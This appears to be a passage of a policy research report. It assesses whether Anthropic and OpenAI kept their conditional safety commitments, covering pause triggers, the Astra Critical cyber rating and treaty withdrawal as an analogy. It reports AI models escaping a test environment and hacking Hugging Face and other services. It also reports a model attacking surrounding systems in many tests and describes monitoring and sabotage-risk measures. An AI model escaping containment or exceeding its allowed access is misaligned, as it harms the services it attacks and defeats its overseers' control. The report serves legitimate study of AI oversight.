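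In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Before that, a model crossed it by significantly helping a moderately resourced, expert-backed team to make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to stand in for scarce human expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it to design and deploy a weapon at least comparable to COVID-19 from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The change raised the ability required of the model but lowered the harm required of the weapon.

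### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for restructuring the policy in February: it had found the thresholds more ambiguous than expected, governments had done little, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It argued that these problems together made the old structure unworkable.

The evidence of danger was ambiguous, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. But where the evidence was unclear, Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway. The ambiguity prevented it from persuading others, because a company that isn't sure its model is dangerous can't easily convince a government to restrict everyone. On its own, this is a reason to improve the tests rather than give up the response.

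The better argument is that precaution costs more at higher levels. The company can afford to add classifiers because a model might be dangerous, but stopping development for a year could ruin it, and the old rule might have required that on a similar degree of doubt.

On government, Anthropic acknowledged that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. It had hoped for more, and wrote that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This reason depends more than the other two on events after 2023. Anthropic had bet that a sufficiently capable model would prompt governments to act, and by February 2026 it thought it was losing that bet.

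The third reason was already known in 2023, when Anthropic foresaw that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone but left them in place anyway. As an example, it cited RAND's fifth and highest security level, which is still unachievable. But Anthropic's recommendations to the industry call for security at roughly the fourth level, even for AI that automates research. The example therefore shows that some conceivable requirement was out of reach, but not that the safeguards Anthropic now recommends were.

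Anthropic considered keeping the pause commitment and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favor, because a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to detect, and the company would have kept the credit for a promise that no longer required anything.

### Whether the promise was binding

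When critics said that people had chosen careers believing the policy was binding, Karnofsky asked for specifics. There are some in the published texts, since the 2025 edition used the words "public commitment" and the changelog for October 2024 referred to maintaining a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Neither shows what anyone told job applicants, but a reader could reasonably have taken either as a promise. Anthropic also said throughout that the policy would change, but this gave readers more reason to expect new thresholds and methods than an end to the general duty to stop.

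Karnofsky's strongest point is that a company has less reason to avoid finding dangers in testing if it no longer has to stop when it finds one. Version 3.0 makes use of this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The reply is that candor is only useful if someone acts on it. Anthropic can't easily rely on governments to respond to its reports, since it gave their slowness as a reason for the change. Williams and Freund's case for revising openly also doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have ruled out pausing on its own.

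Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes its example will lead rivals to improve their own safeguards, which it calls a race to the top. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks better safeguards don't justify a faster race if even the best ones on offer are inadequate. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing on safety and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

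The best answer is Amodei's account of how Anthropic's example spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for safety helps a company a good deal in recruiting, and losing it would be a real penalty for reneging. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

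### The four questions in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy changed what Anthropic had to do at several thresholds, some of which it was closer to reaching than others. Anthropic stressed that it made the changes before reaching the higher levels. This appears to be true of the levels that would have led to a pause, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

The AI R&D-4 threshold was much closer to being crossed. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them.

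Anthropic did not wait for a firm answer. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. It therefore did much of what the trigger would have required without conceding that the trigger had fired. But the nearest equivalent in version 3.0 is the sabotage threshold, for which Anthropic itself plans to describe the risk. It now recommends that the industry as a whole make the strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage, and says it expects to meet that recommendation.

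1. By Anthropic's account the evidence had not met any of the triggers that version 3.0 loosened. AI R&D-4 was a close call.
2. No pause was due. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic published a substantial part of the response early.
3. One trigger was near. The higher ones were further off but not remote. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was writing that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.
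4. Anthropic announced the rewrite and explained it, but did not publish a redline, as it had for version 2.2. The argument that one company could not meet the requirements would have held in 2023. The argument about governments rested on later events.

Based on these answers, Anthropic did not renege on its commitment to pause. It openly withdrew the commitment before the burdensome part applied and replaced it with a weaker one. The change to AI R&D-4 comes closer to moving the goalposts, although the old duty was only a small burden and Anthropic gained little by softening it.

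This is a milder verdict than many critics reached, but it should not reassure anyone who had counted on the pause. A safety promise that is dropped as its trigger approaches gives no protection when it is needed. The rewrite is roughly what the theory of time inconsistency predicts when a party sees that keeping its promise will soon be against its interests. But a party that had learned its plan was bad would do the same, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

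### The delay and release pause of November 2026

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. He did so in the essay that Mowshowitz was answering, published on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably its behavior matches what people intend). Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

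Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. He said the delay could continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

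The release pause resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, since its models' capabilities had outpaced its safeguards and the company waited. But Anthropic had not said beforehand which result would stop a release, or what standard the classifiers must meet before releases resume. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic will end the pause because the classifiers are ready or because a competitor has launched a product. The pretraining delay is even less like a triggered obligation, because Amodei presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard.

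Version 3.1 had added a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and Anthropic later wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The events of November show that it was willing to act on these statements. They also show that a company can restrain itself without an obligation, which weakens the claim that dropping the pause commitment meant Anthropic would never stop for safety.

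Amodei called a delay of six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares nevertheless rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One morning's trading is poor evidence, especially as rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating at the time, but it gives no support to the idea that a short delay for safety is ruinous.

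People who worry about AI risk reacted less warmly. Nolan notes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of the debut. These disputes were about much more than version 3.0, so they don't measure the penalty for that change alone. But they fit the survey experiments, in which the people who most wanted the promised action punished its absence most.

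Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay and most of the lost time is recovered. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

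This is a serious criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but it is less damaging to Amodei's stated purpose, which was to secure the weights and improve alignment before training began. Six weeks of security work may be valuable even if the dangerous model arrives almost on schedule. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Its safety gains will depend more on what these people achieve than on the delay itself.

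Amodei also made a new conditional promise that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small version of the 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to require. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is longer than the delay from the pretraining measure but far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing the industry.

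The waiting period has an advantage over the old pause as a test of whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Its trigger will fire with every new frontier model, complying is easy, and each round will produce a record. Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to that of its employees, so they may be able to see whether its researchers wait the full 14 days.

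In the essay, Amodei makes another conditional promise, in brackets: he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would be as drastic as anything in the 2023 policy, but the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, and the company has no obligation to change them in response to any test result.

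## OpenAI's response when Astra reached its Critical threshold

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before any of its models reached the levels that would have required a pause. OpenAI still had a comparable rule in force when one of its models reached Critical, the top level of its framework. The rule required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, its next major model, had Critical cybersecurity capability, and it released the model two days later.

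### Two versions of the rule

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. They scored the model without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

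If a model reached the critical level without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to have enough safeguards ready "by the time we reach that risk level in our capability development". Work on making the model safer could continue. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

The 2023 document includes a hypothetical scenario much like the situation OpenAI later faced. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast critical cyber risk within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards can keep the risk at the "high" level. If the company can find qualified auditors, they confirm the result before training takes the model past the critical threshold.

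OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this rule in April 2025 and abolished the low and medium levels and the second score. OpenAI called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model flawed, which is fair, because a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a jailbreak would bring the ability back. OpenAI now examines each safeguard and decides whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A High model needs such safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

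For a model with Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber capability, first test | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity and builds working attacks on them "across all software projects" | The same, but "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
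| Critical cyber capability, second test | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets | Unchanged |
| Condition for further development | Risk with safeguards is high or below | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards is medium or below | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
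| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores, as often as an internal advisory group decides | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
| Competitor clause | None | Yes, with conditions |

In both versions, a model meets the trigger by passing either of the two tests. The 2025 wording is easier to meet, since a model that can break into many hardened systems may still fail against some software. OpenAI therefore made this commitment stricter, in a revision that by Zhu's count mostly loosened its commitments.

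### A response left for later

In 2025 OpenAI said little about what a Critical standard would contain. An appendix to its Preparedness Framework lists safeguards and security controls for High models, such as refusal training, monitoring and strict limits on access to the model, but has no equivalent list for Critical models. OpenAI wrote only that its approach would have to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside and outside the company, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described High and Critical as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments", which was much truer of High than of Critical.

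The word "specified" means that the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard, though the company must then have safeguards that meet it. OpenAI also still has a general duty to minimize risk during development, so a document alone would not be enough to resume work.

In the earlier model of signing and performing, a party reneges when the response is too burdensome. A developer that hasn't specified its response in advance can always wait until the trigger fires and then choose one light enough to be worth carrying out. Its compliance therefore reveals less than it would if the response had been fixed beforehand. OpenAI's choice was partly constrained, because a Critical model also had to meet the published High standard.

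### When a rival's conduct allows weaker safeguards

The 2025 competitor clause applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of capability, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

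These conditions are stricter in one way than Anthropic's later terms, under which a careless rival can free the company from its duty to delay merely by being close to having a highly capable model. But they weaken when a rival behaves very badly. If a rival has released a Critical model with no safeguards, almost any filter would be more protective, and OpenAI could argue that a second such model would add little to the overall risk because attackers already had the first.

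OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If this affects the result, the framework does not require OpenAI to announce it publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

### From the July incident to the September release

Two events slowed OpenAI's work that summer. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved.

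On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

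OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company's new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

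OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and wrote that the safeguards were good enough for release. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, is dated 3 September, the day of the release.

| Work | What happened to it | Event OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped immediately after the incident, then resumed case by case under new controls | Hugging Face |
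| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Stopped for two weeks | Both in the August post, Hugging Face in the September post |
| Astra activities that did not meet the stricter controls | Paused from 7 August, with many workloads still waiting on 18 August | The Astra finding |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | Both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Neither singled out |
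| Smaller-scale training and evaluation, other research and customer products | Continued | – |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about the model. That gap does not show how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date and Astra might have needed some of that time anyway.

### What the Astra finding added

The Critical trigger probably didn't cause the two-week pause listed in the table. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI staff also told a security conference that week that the company was slowing research to improve security. The September post says the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI wanted to harden its training infrastructure.

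OpenAI explains some smaller measures more clearly. After the incident, it had required monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also said it applied its strictest security controls to Astra because the model might be Critical. The finding led to more testing of the safeguards against misuse and, according to OpenAI, contributed to the delay of the largest run.

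The incident complicates the argument for capability thresholds, because a rule that begins with a capability rating gives little protection when the developer underestimates the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the company's broadest interruption followed a hack of Hugging Face by models that it had not rated Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do.

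### Evidence, safeguards and approval

OpenAI based the Critical rating partly on long laboratory tests. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. Staff then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through the access controls of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

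Irregular, a security company, independently tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these limits to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one.

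The company put several layers of protection in place before release:

- For its own work on Astra, it encrypted copies of the model, isolated risky tasks from the internet and other networks, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Monitors could alert people with the power to stop a task.
- It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and added classifiers to catch what the model did not refuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor.
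- It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI expected its restrictions to block some legitimate defensive work as well.
- It extended monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers' use of Astra with tools. The system can pause or end many conversations, though some requests are beyond its power to stop, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes.

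Four private organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when it could not solve a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

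OpenAI itself decided that all this was sufficient. Staff compiled an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership approved the launch. The 2025 framework defines the leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but no outsider can. Irregular and the other testers contributed evidence but had no power over the release.

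The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The 2023 framework made that team responsible for scoring models and sending monthly reports to the leadership and the board, so disbanding it would have removed an important internal check. The system card does show that some process for testing models and advising the leadership was still operating in September.

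### The four questions under each text

| Question | December 2023 text | April 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence meet the trigger? | Doubtful for the capability itself, but a forecast was enough | Yes by 1 September, and uncertain on 7 August |
| Did OpenAI perform the full response on time? | Probably late | Largely, by its own judgement, but without a complete halt |
| How close was firing when the text changed? | About 16 months away | OpenAI announced a revision after the August finding but rated Astra under the existing text |
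| Were the procedure and reasons sound? | OpenAI gave a good reason for dropping the second score, and a weaker one for the competitor clause | Too early to judge the revision |

The first test in the 2023 trigger is difficult to apply because of the words "all software projects", and Irregular's result suggests that Astra did not meet it. The alternative test, a novel attack carried out from a high-level goal, is the same in the 2023 and 2025 versions. OpenAI has not said which test Astra met, but its summary, that Astra can attack "many well-protected systems", is closer to the 2025 wording of the first test.

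The 2023 rule also applied when OpenAI forecast critical risk, and it required safeguards by the time the model reached that level. OpenAI could not rule out the capability on 7 August, so it should at least have treated it as a serious possibility. On 18 August it was still moving Astra's workloads to more secure environments. If the model already had the capability when staff tested it in early August, some of the safeguards came too late. In the 2023 hypothetical scenario, by contrast, the forecast came six months ahead.

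The release might have met the 2023 framework, which required OpenAI to bring Astra's risk down to medium and allowed it to count restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. In one evaluation, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a demonstration attack when it had the standard protections for ordinary users, and 92 percent when it had the access settings that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. But OpenAI did not publish a score on the old scale, and a low completion rate in its own tests does not show how well a determined attacker would do.

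Under the 2025 text, the answer to the second question depends on when the trigger fired. The threshold describes what a model "can" do, so Astra arguably had not met it when OpenAI said it could not rule out the capability. OpenAI still had to add safeguards during development, because the framework also requires them for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. It met that requirement at least in part when it tightened its controls on 7 August.

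If the trigger fired only on 1 September, there was little left to halt. OpenAI announced the rating and said it was satisfied with the safeguards in the same post, and it had restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days earlier. A developer that waits for certainty before issuing a rating can finish its safeguards in the meantime and never face a formal halt. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it disclosed the possibility within a day, but a less open company would still have an incentive to delay.

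If the trigger instead fired on 7 August, OpenAI's response fell short of the plain meaning of "halt further development". OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation because that work already met the new security controls. It could reply that it had specified those controls by then, so the halt no longer applied to work that complied with them. That reading fits the rule's purpose, which was to prevent unsafe development rather than all development, but OpenAI also had the most to gain from it. Outsiders can't check the reading because OpenAI did not publish a Critical standard equivalent to its list for High models.

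OpenAI's 2025 amendment to the rule was not goalpost-moving in the narrow sense. The Critical threshold was still remote, since OpenAI didn't release a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, and its objection to the old scoring method would have been valid at any time.

### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI's handling of Astra is some of the best evidence so far that a capability threshold can change a developer's behavior. OpenAI applied a definition it had written 16 months earlier, and it acted before the evidence was conclusive. It told the public and the government, restricted access to the most dangerous features and released the model only after adding safeguards, all without invoking its competitor clause. It had room to conclude that Astra was below the threshold, but it did not. Karnofsky had described a strong pull towards that kind of conclusion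 at Anthropic when crossing a threshold would be burdensome.

OpenAI credits the framework with guiding its response, as it had when models approached the High threshold for biology in 2025. This is plausible, because the definition gave staff something specific to test for and the published rule would have made it embarrassing to say nothing. The Hugging Face incident makes the framework's effect harder to isolate, because OpenAI had just lost control of its models and might have tightened security around a strong hacking model anyway.

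The main weakness is that OpenAI decided what response was sufficient after seeing Astra's results. It never said beforehand what share of jailbreaks a Critical model must refuse, so nobody can say whether 91.5 percent passed. The same is true of the decision to restart the large run. OpenAI reported that it had set stricter requirements for the safety and security of the training environment, but outsiders don't know what they were or how narrowly the run met them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, and that update would have been the natural place to write the standard down.

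Waiting had an advantage, because in April 2025 OpenAI knew much less about how a model like Astra would behave, and a detailed standard written then might have required the wrong safeguards. The monitoring system, for example, incorporates lessons from an incident that nobody had anticipated. But even without that knowledge, OpenAI could have named the people who would have to approve a return to training, required an outside review, or promised to publish the standard before resuming work.

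The trigger therefore worked better than the response. OpenAI recognised the danger, said so, and spent money and time on reducing it. A company that only wanted to appear compliant could have spent much less. But the Astra case does not show whether OpenAI would accept a long halt that it could not shorten on its own, because the company judged its safeguards sufficient within four weeks and the framework did not require it to wait for anyone else to agree.

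### The revision announced in August

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It wanted a broader approach that reflected what future models could do and where they would operate. Only the urgency of this plan was new, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements from May 2026, had already said that the company would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

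OpenAI published a related post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It covers safeguards at each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had promised in August to combine this range of safeguards. It is unclear whether the company has adopted a new version of the framework, or how a new version would affect the Critical level and the duty to halt.

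The April 2025 text has the same gap in its other two areas, which are AI self-improvement and biology and chemistry. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry and below High for self-improvement in the system card. It has begun preparing for Critical biological capability by developing four detailed threat scenarios and holding a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, which helped it expand a list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI publishes a standard based on this work before a model reaches the Critical level, outsiders will be able to compare its response with a promise it could not have tailored to that model.

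OpenAI can no longer write the cybersecurity standard in advance, because the trigger has fired. It could still use a revision to make its obligations clearer, by publishing the requirements it applied to Astra and committing to keep them for later models. If it removed the halt or raised the Critical threshold above Astra's level, it would be reneging by changing the rule after the trigger fired, unless it could show that the old rule had been mistaken for reasons unrelated to the burden of complying.

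## Treaties that states reinterpreted or left when they began to bind

A developer's leaders can rewrite its safety framework alone, while a state can't rewrite a treaty alone but can usually leave after giving notice. Governments had to choose whether to stay in treaties long before AI developers had frameworks. Three treaties show what happened when a duty that was easy to meet at signature became hard to meet: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and the 1997 Ottawa ban on anti-personnel landmines.

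These treaties imposed unconditional duties, not if-then commitments. Members of the landmine ban, for example, promised never to use mines "under any circumstances". Like if-then commitments, though, the duties are burdensome mainly in a contingency that a signatory may expect never to face, such as a war with a neighbor. When an if-then commitment's trigger fires, the developer gets evidence that the promised safeguard is needed, whereas Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the mine ban more burdensome for Russia's neighbors without giving them new information about what mines do to civilians. The treaty record may therefore exaggerate how readily a party would abandon a conditional safety promise.

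### How often states leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, used records from the United Nations and other treaty offices to count 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every withdrawal. Legal scholars had assumed that states almost never left treaties, but nobody had counted before. The number of withdrawals grew after the Second World War, but so did the numbers of states and treaties, and the rate of withdrawal stayed level or fell slightly.

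A few treaties account for many of the withdrawals. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost even one member through withdrawal. The share was 14 percent for treaties from the late 1940s, which may mean that states were leaving agreements that no longer mattered. Some withdrawals are formalities, because a state may have to leave the old version of a treaty when it joins the new one.

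*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) focuses on the more contentious cases, in which one state leaves a treaty and the other members remain bound. In a larger dataset from 1945 to 2010, Schmidt counted 572 of these exits and 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

Withdrawals from international organisations are also rare. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, with no rising trend. According to Good Authority, a withdrawal occurred in 2 percent of country-years. States did not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that states mostly use exit to bargain. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal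 Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. A later return is less reassuring for a safety promise, because the party may have been absent during the years when its restraint mattered.

These rates are a poor guide to what a party does under strain, because most of the memberships counted never burdened the member much. The landmine ban had 166 members in 2025, and five of them (3 percent) gave notice that year. All five are among the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia. A prediction of what Finland would do based on the general rate would have been badly wrong. Five in six is not an estimate for other treaties either, because the group was picked with hindsight and its members did not decide independently. It does show that the useful rate would be the share of parties that leave once their duty has become burdensome, which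 none of these datasets records.

### What leaving costs

Schmidt measured the penalty for leaving using the 222 cases in which a state was the first to quit a treaty unilaterally. Schmidt compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to it, matched on factors including trade, democracy and past cooperation with the state that left. For each state, Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties it ratified each year.

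Before the exit, the remaining members and the comparison group followed parallel trends. Over the seven years after it, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer of the leaver's treaties than the comparison group did. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty could also see the withdrawal but did not change their behavior.

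Schmidt argues that the remaining members trust the leaver less because they experience the broken commitment directly and bear its consequences. A simple theory of reputation would predict that everyone trusts the leaver less. Similarly, in the survey experiments, people who wanted the promised action punished its absence most. Much of L in the earlier model therefore seems to come from the parties that a withdrawal lets down, so a developer whose customers never relied on its pause commitment may have little to fear from them.

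The average of 7.9 percent is probably too low for a famous treaty, because Schmidt found a larger effect when an exit attracted more public attention, and the data include many exits that hardly anyone noticed. The data also leave out states that stopped complying without giving notice. States that expected a heavy penalty presumably stayed in, so the recorded exits are disproportionately those for which states expected a lighter one. Only nine of the 222 exits concerned security treaties, so the study is a weak guide to arms control.

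### The lawful ways out

Most modern treaties contain an exit clause. As with escape clauses, an easy exit attracts members but also makes leaving more tempting. Helfer adds that partners invest less in an agreement that might not last, and that states may violate a treaty that is too hard to leave. Treaties usually compromise by requiring notice before a state leaves, and some also make states wait a minimum number of years before they can give notice.

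| Treaty | Notice | Reasons the state must give | Limit on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | The "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its "supreme interests" | None beyond the state's own judgement of those events |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | One year | None | No notice during the first three years |
| Ottawa landmine ban (1997) | Six months | A full explanation | A state in an armed conflict when the notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends |
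| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | None | A state that gives notice during a conflict remains bound until peace and the return of protected people |

Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw only if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The legal scholar Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972 that the withdrawing state alone decides whether events meet this standard. It must still explain its decision publicly, which lets other governments contest its reasons.

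A state without a usable exit clause may appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, but its conditions are hard to meet. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a border. The argument has rarely succeeded in court. Hungary lost when it tried it before the International Court of Justice in 1997 to get out of a dam project on the Danube. Helfer quotes a 2004 judgement that no state had ever won a court case on this ground, which is slightly too strong, because in 1998 the European Court of Justice accepted the European Community's suspension of trade concessions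 to Yugoslavia after war broke out there.

The requirement that nobody foresaw the change nearly rules out using a trigger's firing as grounds for abandoning a conditional promise. The parties wrote the trigger into the text, so none of them can claim that its firing surprised them. They could at most argue that something else had changed, such as the number of rivals.

*Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) notes that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, and that the law presumes that a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Unlike a state that cheats, one that leaves lawfully warns its partners, gives up its vote and accepts public scrutiny. Its partners still lose the restraint they bargained for, but they have six months or a year to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI owe outsiders no comparable warning under their own frameworks.

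### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

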